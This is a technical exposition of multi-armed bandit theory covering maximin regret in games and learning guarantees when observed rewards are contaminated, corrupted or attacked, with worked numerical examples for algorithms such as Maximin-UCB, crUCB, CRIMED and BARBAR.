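If nature could set arm 2's mean only between 0 and 0.4, for example, regret over 10,000 rounds would be at most about 370. Kosoy's 2024 thesis proves logarithmic regret under such a condition, which compares the best arm's minimum with the other arms' maximum.

Credal sets are convex, so the means that nature can give an arm form an interval. If an arm's worst-case value is below V* but its highest mean is at least V*, the interval includes means just below V*. Nature can then use the same disguise as in the free case.

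### Logarithmic maximin regret in games

Ito and colleagues nevertheless prove logarithmic bounds on maximin regret in games where the learner has finitely many arms and the opponent has finitely many moves. Each combination of an arm and a move has a fixed mean reward unknown to the learner. Both sides choose at the same time, but the opponent can base its move on all earlier rounds. The benchmark is again V*.

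The results depend on what the learner sees and on whether the game has a pure equilibrium. A pure equilibrium is a combination of one arm and one move from which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. It is strict if each side would do worse by changing alone.

| Learner sees | Type of game | Algorithm | Maximin regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | Strict pure equilibrium | Tsallis-INF | order log T |
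| Rewards only | No pure equilibrium | Tsallis-INF | bounded |
| Rewards only | Any other | Tsallis-INF | order √T |
| Rewards and moves | Any | Maximin-UCB | order log T |

The following game has a strict pure equilibrium at arm 1 and move L. V* is 0.5, and arm 2's maximin gap is 0.2.

| Arm | Move L | Move R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Maximin-UCB pulls the arm whose lowest upper bound is highest. As long as the bounds hold, the lowest one for arm 1 is at least V*, so the lowest one for the chosen arm is too. Whatever move the opponent makes, the combination that results must therefore have an upper bound of at least V*. If a combination's mean is below V* by some amount g, this can happen at most about 6 ln T / g² times, and regret is at most of the order of

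sum over combinations below V* of (log T / g).

The game-dependent constant is the sum of 1/g. In the example, only arm 2 with move L is below V*, with g = 0.2, so regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 280.

The proof relies on the learner seeing the opponent's moves. It makes no assumption about equilibria and does not need the opponent to commit first. Maximin-UCB does not randomise, so an opponent that knows the algorithm and the history can already predict the next arm. Suppose the opponent can give the free arm a mean of 0.4975 only by mixing a move that always gives 1 with a move that always gives 0. The learner sees each use of the second move and discovers after at most about 220 of them that the arm can give less than 0.5. If the opponent also had a single move that gave the arm a mean of 0.4975, g would be 0.0025 for that move and the bound would be far larger. The constant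 thus depends on the smallest shortfall of any combination of arm and move, which can be much smaller than the maximin gap.

### When the opponent's commitment matters

The order of moves matters when the learner sees only its rewards. If the opponent in the example plays R with probability q, arm 1 has mean reward 0.5 + 0.2q and arm 2 has mean reward 0.3 + 0.6q.

| Probability of R | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 1's lead |
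|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 1/6 | 0.533 | 0.400 | 0.133 |
| 1/3 | 0.567 | 0.500 | 0.067 |
| 1/2 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |

The opponent can make the arms look the same only by raising both means to 0.6, and the learner's expected reward is then 0.1 above V* whichever arm it pulls. Arm 2's mean reward is below V* only when q is below 1/3, and arm 1's mean is then more than 0.067 higher than arm 2's.

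The proof for Tsallis-INF uses this trade-off. If the opponent departs from L in C rounds, arm 1 would earn 0.2C more than V* in total. The departures also increase the amount by which Tsallis-INF falls short of arm 1's total, but by at most the order of √(C log T). For large C the gain outweighs this loss, so the opponent can do the most damage by departing in on the order of log T rounds.

In Kosoy's protocol, nature sees the arm first, so the trade-off disappears. Nature can play L whenever the learner pulls arm 1, and R slightly less than a third of the time when the learner pulls arm 2. Arm 1 then has mean 0.5 and arm 2 has mean just below 0.5. If the learner must also allow for a game in which arm 2 always gives a reward slightly above 0.5, the two-case argument applies again and regret is of order √T.

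Commitment does not guarantee regret below order √T if the best arm's reward doesn't depend on the opponent's move. Ito and colleagues give an example in which arm 1 always has mean 0, while arm 2 has mean 0 under one move and −1 under the other. An opponent that plays the second move with probability 1/√T makes arm 2 slightly worse than arm 1 without raising the reward of either arm. The equilibrium is not strict, and the learner cannot avoid regret of order √T. Regret of this order is also unavoidable with the free arm when the other arm always has mean 0.5, even if nature commits first.

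The trade-off is also weak when the equilibrium is barely strict. Let Δ_r be the smallest amount the learner loses by leaving the equilibrium, and Δ_c the smallest amount the opponent gives up by leaving it. Both are 0.2 in the example. Arm 1's lead of 0.067 is their product divided by 0.6, the amount by which R raises arm 2's reward. When both gaps are small, the learner may have to detect a lead of order Δ_r × Δ_c. Ito and colleagues prove that a learner that sees only its rewards can't avoid regret of order 1/(Δ_r × Δ_c) or √T, whichever is smaller, on some games.

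Their upper bound for Tsallis-INF has large constants, which they did not try to optimise. For the example game, it falls below their √T bound only after about 400 million rounds.

Games without a pure equilibrium are easier, because a learner that randomises can guarantee more than V*. In the earlier example with a left and a right arm, V* is 0, but choosing the arm by flipping a fair coin guarantees 0.5, as long as the opponent cannot see how the coin lands. Tsallis-INF's total reward is at most 4√(2T) + 1 below what the coin guarantees, so its maximin regret is at most 4√(2T) + 1 − 0.5T. This bound is never more than 17 and soon becomes negative.

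### A logarithmic rate against the stronger benchmark

Maximin-UCB has no such guarantee against the value that randomising can achieve. Earlier work achieved polylogarithmic regret against this value only for games with two arms and two moves, or when the learner saw noisy rewards for every combination of arm and move in each round. Zhang extends the result to all finite games in which the learner sees its own reward and the opponent's move. Regret is at most a game-dependent constant times (log T)². The opponent may know the learner's probabilities, but not which arm the learner has drawn.

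Learning is difficult because the learner cannot make the opponent play a particular move. Zhang's algorithm assumes that each combination of arm and move gives the highest possible reward until it has observed that combination enough times. It plays close to an estimated equilibrium, and after each of the opponent's moves it shifts slightly towards arms that do well against that move. An opponent that uses some moves rarely, to keep the learner's estimates of them poor, has to use others more often. The learner can exploit this imbalance, and Zhang proves that the extra reward makes up for most of the reward lost through poor estimates.

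## Regret guarantees when observed rewards are contaminated

So far the learner has observed the rewards it collected. In practice, some recorded rewards may be unrelated to the arm pulled. For example, crowdworkers rate lessons without reading them, bots click on advertisements, and sensors fail. The learner usually cannot tell which records are wrong.

### Contamination, corruption budgets and heavy tails

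The standard model comes from Huber's 1964 work on robust statistics. When the learner pulls an arm whose own reward distribution is P, it observes a draw from P with probability 1 − ε and a draw from an arbitrary distribution H with probability ε. The observed reward therefore has the distribution

(1 − ε)P + εH.

Each observed reward is drawn from a mixture (1 − ε)P + εH, where P is the arm's clean reward distribution, H is the contaminating distribution and ε is the contamination rate. The arm's clean mean is the mean of P. H can differ between arms and change from round to round. For rewards in [0,1], the set of mixtures over all possible H is a credal set. The ambiguity about H is irreducible, meaning that more samples don't remove it.

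A corruption budget instead limits the total change to the rewards over the whole run. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, take the largest change to any arm's reward in each round and require these changes to add up to at most C. For rewards in [0,1], a budget of 100 is enough to replace 1% of the rewards in a run of 10,000 rounds, but only 0.01% in a run of a million. Unlike a fixed contamination rate, a fixed budget therefore matters less as the run gets longer.

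Heavy-tailed rewards also produce outliers, but these are genuine. Suppose one arm pays 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0, so its mean is 1. Another arm always pays 0, but its reward is wrongly recorded as 1,000 with probability 0.001. The observed rewards from the two arms have the same distribution. A learner that discards outliers will estimate both means as 0, which is correct only for the second arm.

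In *Visible Tails*, Do and Nguyen (2026) work out when a learner can discard outliers from genuine heavy-tailed rewards and still have low regret. Roughly, the best arm's rare rewards must contribute no more to its mean than a constant multiple of the error that the spread of its other rewards would suggest. The first arm in the example fails this condition because its other rewards are all 0 and have no spread.

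The cause of outliers in real data can be unclear. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) gives the example of a beekeeper who chooses between treatments for varroa mites and counts the dead mites by hand. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution with mean 100, their standard deviation would be 10, but published counts have a standard deviation above 200. Some of this spread may be real, and some may come from counting errors.

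### How contamination changes the worst-case ranking

If rewards lie in [0,1], the worst contamination replaces a share ε of them with 0. An arm with clean mean μ then has the worst-case mean

(1 − ε)μ.

Contaminating every arm at the same rate multiplies all the means by the same factor, so their order does not change. Unequal rates can reverse the order, as the table shows for arms A and B.

| Case | Arm | Clean mean | Contamination rate | Worst-case mean |
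|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | A | 0.6 | 0.05 | **0.570** |
| Equal rates | B | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| Unequal rates | A | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.450 |
| Unequal rates | B | 0.5 | 0.05 | **0.475** |

With B's rate at 0.05, the order reverses once A's rate exceeds about 0.21. If contaminated rewards have no lower limit, every arm has a worst-case mean of minus infinity, so the maximin objective cannot rank them.

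In the second case, the learner's choice should depend on whether the contamination changes the reward itself or only the observed value. If arm A is a machine that sometimes breaks down and pays 0, B is the safer choice. If the machine always pays correctly but its meter sometimes shows 0, A is still the better arm.

### Regret on the rewards actually received

If the learner actually receives the contaminated rewards, V* is 0.57 in the case with equal rates. The finite-arm UCB bound on maximin regret still applies, since it requires only that every pull of the best worst-case arm has a mean of at least V*. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 609, so UCB's expected total reward is at least 5,700 − 609 = 5,091.

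The learner does not need to know ε, and the gap between the arms can be arbitrarily small. If contamination makes the two arms look the same, they also give the same reward, so the learner loses nothing by confusing them. With unequal rates, V* is 0.475 and the same bound guarantees at least 4,141.

### Clean-reward regret and the gap threshold

Clean-reward regret is T times the best clean mean, minus the sum of the clean means of the arms pulled. It suits problems in which contamination affects only the recorded rewards, not the actual ones. For example, a lesson may teach students well even if some of them rate it carelessly. Under this definition, mistaking a worse arm for the best one increases regret.

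Suppose each arm pays 1 or 0, and the better arm has clean mean p and the other p − Δ. Contamination can lower the first arm's observed mean to (1 − ε)p and raise the second arm's to (1 − ε)(p − Δ) + ε. Nature can make the two arms look identical if the first of these is no higher than the second, which simplifies to

Δ ≤ ε / (1 − ε), or equivalently ε ≥ Δ / (1 + Δ).

For arms A and B, which have a gap of 0.1, the threshold is ε = 1/11, or about 0.091. At this rate, contamination can make the observed reward equal 1 with probability 6/11 for both arms.

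A second problem, in which A and B swap clean means, shows that regret is then linear in T. Nature can produce the same observed probability of 6/11 for both arms in both problems, so the learner behaves the same way in both. Every pull adds 0.1 to the regret in one problem or the other, so the two regrets sum to 0.1T. Regret is therefore at least 0.05T in at least one problem, or 500 over 10,000 rounds.

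Below the threshold, ordinary UCB still works. The lowest observed mean of A exceeds the highest observed mean of B by (1 − ε)Δ − ε. This is the stronger kind of gap that gives logarithmic maximin regret, so UCB stops pulling B after at most about

8 ln T / ((1 − ε)Δ − ε)²

pulls. The table shows what this means for A and B over a million rounds.

| Contamination rate | Smallest observed gap | Largest number of pulls of B | Largest clean-reward regret |
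|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 11,052 | 1,105 |
| 0.02 | 0.078 | 18,166 | 1,817 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 54,580 | 5,458 |
| 0.08 | 0.012 | 767,528 | 76,753 |

This calculation assumes that contamination occurs at random. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of adversary. An oblivious adversary chooses all the contamination distributions in advance. A prescient one knows every clean reward, past and future, and which rounds will be contaminated. A malicious one can also make contamination more likely for particular clean rewards.

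A malicious adversary can contaminate only the rewards where doing so does the most damage. For arm A, it replaces only 1s with 0s, since replacing a 0 with another 0 changes nothing. It can lower A's observed mean from 0.6 to 0.6 − ε and raise B's from 0.5 to 0.5 + ε. These means are equal at ε = 0.05, so the threshold falls from 0.091 to 0.05, half the gap between the true means.

### Trimming outliers inside UCB

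Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, study an even more informed adversary. It knows all the clean rewards before play begins, sees each arm the learner picks, and can replace rewards with any numbers, however large. Its only restriction is that at every point, at most a share ε of each arm's rewards so far can be contaminated, so it cannot use its whole allowance at the start.

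A single huge number can ruin an ordinary average, so their algorithm, crUCB (for "contamination robust UCB"), replaces the average with one of two robust estimates. Suppose an arm has 100 recorded rewards and the learner allows for 5% contamination:

- The trimmed mean drops the five lowest and the five highest rewards and averages the other 90.
- The shorth mean finds the shortest interval that contains 95 of the rewards and averages those.

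If at most five rewards are contaminated, any contaminated reward that survives the trimming lies between two clean ones, so it cannot move the estimate far. The shorth mean can work better when the contaminated rewards are all on one side and are not extreme.

In each round, crUCB picks the arm with the highest value of

robust mean + (σ₀ / (1 − 2α)) × √(4 ln t / N).

α is the learner's upper limit on the contamination rate, and σ₀ is an upper limit on the noise, which is 1/2 for rewards in [0,1]. As in the UCB rule, t is the current round and N is the arm's number of pulls.

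The bonus shrinks as N grows, but the error from contamination does not. If clean rewards are bounded by b, Niss and Tewari's bound on this error for the trimmed mean is 4αb/(1 − 2α). They therefore require

ε ≤ α ≤ Δ / (4(Δ + 4b)),

where Δ is the minimum gap. For a gap of 0.1 and rewards bounded by 1, the limit is 0.1/16.4, or about 0.006. At this rate, the errors in the two arms' estimates can add up to about half the gap, which leaves the other half for sampling noise. The corresponding limit for the shorth mean is about 0.003.

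Under this condition, the clean-reward regret of crUCB is of order σ₀√(KT log T), the same as for ordinary UCB without contamination. The proof shows that crUCB pulls each inferior arm at most 64σ₀² ln T / Δ² + 15 times. For A and B over a million rounds, this gives upper bounds of about 22,100 pulls of the inferior arm and about 2,200 in regret, twice the bound for ordinary UCB on clean data.

The √T rate does not cover small gaps, because the condition rules them out. Without that condition, Niss and Tewari obtain a bound with an extra term proportional to αT. Some such term is unavoidable, because when the gap equals the Bernoulli threshold of ε/(1 − ε), the argument with swapped arms gives a regret of at least εT/2.

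crUCB's proven limit of 0.006 is much stricter than necessary when the range of rewards is known. A learner can clip every recorded reward to [0,1], so that a share ε of contaminated rewards moves an arm's average by at most ε. If it then runs ordinary UCB, the usual argument limits the pulls of an inferior arm to about 8 ln T / (Δ − 2ε)². For a gap of 0.1, this bound holds for any contamination rate below 0.05, about eight times crUCB's limit, and the learner does not need to know the rate. Trimming also gives little protection when rewards are only 0 or 1, because it cannot distinguish a false 1 from a true one.

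Contamination rates in practice are often higher than either limit. Niss and Tewari cite estimates that 2–30% of crowdworkers give low-quality responses and that the rate of careless answers in surveys is most often around 8–12%. The condition for crUCB with the trimmed mean cannot hold at contamination rates above 5%, because the gap cannot exceed b.

Their simulations are more encouraging. They used five arms with rewards from 0 to 10 and a gap of 1 (0.1 on the unit scale). The theory again covers contamination rates only up to 0.006, but they tested rates of 0.05 and 0.1 over 1,000 rounds. Contamination affected crUCB only slightly, and it had lower regret than UCB, Exp3 and Tsallis-INF. But each result is an average of only ten runs, and the simulated adversary contaminated rewards at random times with random values. When it instead contaminated the first rewards of the run, which breaks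 the model's restriction, every algorithm did badly.

### Rewards without a known range

Robust estimates are more useful when the possible range of rewards is much wider than their usual spread. Basu and colleagues assume only that each arm's clean rewards have a finite variance, with a known upper limit. Contamination strikes at random and does not depend on the learner's choices. Their lower bounds replace the ordinary gap with a corrupted gap,

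Δ(1 − ε) − 2εσ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the arm's clean rewards. When the gap is small compared with σ, the number of pulls needed is of order log T times σ² divided by the square of the corrupted gap. With σ = 1/2, the largest possible value for rewards in [0,1], the corrupted gap is the smallest observed gap from the Bernoulli example. It reaches zero at the same threshold of 0.091.

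Basu and colleagues' algorithm, HuberUCB, uses an estimate that treats rewards near the centre as an average does and limits the influence of distant ones. When the ordinary gap is below σ, they give it a logarithmic regret bound that depends on the same corrupted gap. But a positive corrupted gap cannot guarantee logarithmic regret for every distribution with finite variance. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, while another always gives 0 but has 1% of its rewards wrongly recorded as 10. The gap is 0.1 and the first arm's standard deviation is about 1, so the corrupted gap is 0.079. Yet the observed rewards have the same distribution for both arms, so no learner can tell which arm is better.

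Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On Private and Robust Bandits*, prove the general version of this limit. They assume that the average of |reward|ᵏ is at most 1 for some k ≥ 2, which restricts large rewards more strictly as k increases. Leaving aside the cost of privacy, which they also study, the worst-case clean-reward regret is at least of order

√(KT) + ε^(1 − 1/k) × T.

With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the second term is 1,000 for k = 2 and approaches 100 as k grows. Wu and colleagues match this bound up to logarithmic factors with an algorithm that cuts off large rewards and eliminates arms in batches of doubling size.

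The same square root of ε appears in recent work on Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action in each state. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) proves that a trimmed mean of M contaminated samples estimates the true mean with an error of order σ(√ε + √(log(1/δ)/M)). More samples shrink only the second term. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) uses a related estimator that sets upper and lower cutoffs from half of the samples, clips the other half to those cutoffs, and averages the clipped values.

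### The exact limit for Gaussian arms

More precise results are possible if the learner knows the shape of the clean distributions. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that clean rewards are normally distributed with a known variance, and estimates each mean by the median of the observed rewards. Contamination shifts the median most when all the false rewards fall on one side of it. If the clean rewards have a standard deviation of 1, this shift is Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution.

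Nature can move the medians of two arms towards each other, so the smallest gap that a learner can detect is

2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

Contamination can make the arms indistinguishable when the reward gap is at most 0.025 standard deviations at a contamination rate of 1%, 0.28 at 10% and 1.93 at 40%. Logarithmic regret is possible when the gap is larger.

CRIMED pulls the arm with the lowest score. Each arm's score is the evidence that it is not the best, plus the logarithm of its number of pulls. The evidence measures how well the data could distinguish the arm from the apparent best one after the most misleading contamination. For any contamination rate below 1/2, CRIMED's regret asymptotically matches the lower bound of Agrawal and colleagues, including the constant, as long as every inferior arm's gap is large enough to detect.

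CRIMED has to know the contamination rate ε, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that no learner can build a confidence interval for a clean mean without some limit on ε. For example, if ε can be 1/2, an even mixture of two distributions could be the first contaminated by the second or the reverse, so the learner can't tell which one is clean. UCB with clipped rewards avoids this problem because it only has to rank the arms correctly, not estimate their clean means.

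### Choosing the best arm instead of minimising regret

Altschuler and colleagues argue that cumulative regret is the wrong goal under contamination. They instead study how to find the best arm with high probability in as few pulls as possible. In their example, a researcher surveys academics to find out whether statistics, mathematics or computer science pays best, but some respondents hide their salaries and others report a yearly figure instead of a monthly one.

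Their main reason is that a contaminated reward can be any number, so a total that includes such rewards is a poor measure of the learner's choices. Even when the range of rewards is known, contamination can dominate the total. If salaries lie between zero and a million dollars, 10% contamination can move a department's average by about $100,000. The median usually moves much less, because most salaries are close to it.

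Suppose salaries in each department are roughly normal with a standard deviation of $30,000, and the best department pays $20,000 more than the next. If the contamination is random, a learner that clips salaries to the possible range can rank the departments at contamination rates up to about 2%, while one that compares medians can tolerate rates up to about 21%.

The objection applies to regret on observed rewards, and Niss and Tewari agree with it there. They point out that regret can even be negative if it compares the best arm's clean rewards with the learner's observed rewards. Regret on clean rewards avoids the problem because it excludes the contamination. Whether to minimize that regret or only find the best arm then depends on whether the pulls matter in themselves. Pat's survey answers have no value beyond the final choice, so finding the best arm is the natural goal. A teacher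 who tries out explanations on real students also cares about the students who get the worse ones.

The arm with the highest median reward may not have the highest mean. For example, an arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise has a median of 0 and a mean of 0.4, while an arm that always gives 0.3 has a median and mean of 0.3. Altschuler and colleagues use the median because arbitrary contamination makes the mean impossible to estimate without further assumptions about the clean distributions.

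They measure difficulty by an effective gap, the difference between two arms' medians minus the most that contamination can shift each median. The number of samples needed depends on this gap much as it does on the ordinary gap without contamination, and their upper and lower bounds match up to a small logarithmic factor. For Gaussian arms with random contamination, the effective gap reaches zero exactly at CRIMED's minimum gap.

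### Guarantees with a fixed corruption budget

If the adversary has a corruption budget C, no gap condition is needed, but regret grows with C. The adversary can set every reward to 0 until its budget runs out. The learner gets no information about the arms in those first C rounds, so if the gap between arms is large, its regret is of order C.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced this model in 2018, with a regret bound that multiplied the usual gap-dependent sum by KC. Gupta and colleagues made the cost of corruption additive. Their algorithm, BARBAR, has regret of at most the order of

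KC + sum over inferior arms of (1/Δ),

up to logarithmic factors, and does not need to know C. It divides the run into epochs of increasing length. In each epoch, it pulls every arm a number of times inversely proportional to the square of its estimated gap, using estimates from the previous epoch only. It never eliminates an arm, so a good arm that looked bad because of corruption gets another chance.

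Gupta and colleagues show that BARBAR can tolerate a contamination budget C of order √(T/K) with almost no loss on the hardest ordinary problems. With four arms, that is about 50 in 10,000 rounds (0.5% of the rewards) and 500 in a million (0.05%). A budget guarantee is therefore weak against a constant contamination rate, because C then grows in proportion to T.

*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removes the factor of K from the corruption term. In BARBAR, epoch length depends on the estimated gaps, so an adversary can use its corruption budget in one epoch to make the next much longer, which gives the inferior arms many extra pulls. Hu and Chen's algorithm, BARBAT, fixes the length of each epoch in advance and gives the spare pulls to the arm that looks best. With ten arms and a budget of 500, this reduces the corruption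 term from the order of 5,000 to the order of 500.

Hu and Chen note that Tsallis-INF and related algorithms already had a corruption term of order C before BARBAT, with one fewer logarithmic factor in the rest of the bound. BARBAT's advantage is that it avoids solving an optimisation problem in every round and extends more easily to several learners working in parallel.

### Attacks that depend on the chosen arm

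In Gupta and colleagues' model, the adversary corrupts the rewards before the learner randomly draws its arm. An attacker that sees the arm first can do more damage with the same budget C. Against such an attacker, *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves regret of order (K/Δ) log T + KC, up to logarithmic factors, when the learner knows C, and √(KT) + KC² when the learner does not. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, KC² exceeds √(KT) once C is above about 8, ignoring constants and logarithms.

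*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a simple reason why an unknown attack budget is harmful. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1/4 and another always gives 1/8. A learner whose regret without an attack is at most R pulls the second arm at most 8R times. Now suppose the second arm's true reward is 3/8, and an attacker subtracts 1/4 each time the learner pulls it. The learner sees the same rewards as before, so it still pulls the second arm at most 8R times and loses 1/8 in each remaining round. The attack uses a budget of at most 2R. If R is 50, a budget of 100 is enough to cause a regret of at least 1,200 over 10,000 rounds.

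This attack needs less corruption when the learner has lower regret on clean data. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff. UCB-based methods can have linear regret after only about log T corrupted rewards. A version of Exp3 with an added penalty keeps its guarantees as long as the number of corrupted rewards grows more slowly than √T, but its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, even on clean data.

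Randomised algorithms have their own weakness because they give a large weight to rewards from arms they rarely pull. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies linear bandits in which the attacker sees the chosen arm and the feature weights may change from round to round. Such an attacker can save its budget for rounds when the learner draws an unlikely arm. If the learner draws an arm with probability 0.01 and divides its reward by that probability, as Exp3 does, changing the reward by 1 changes the arm's estimated total by 100. The learner in this model has to know the budget in advance.
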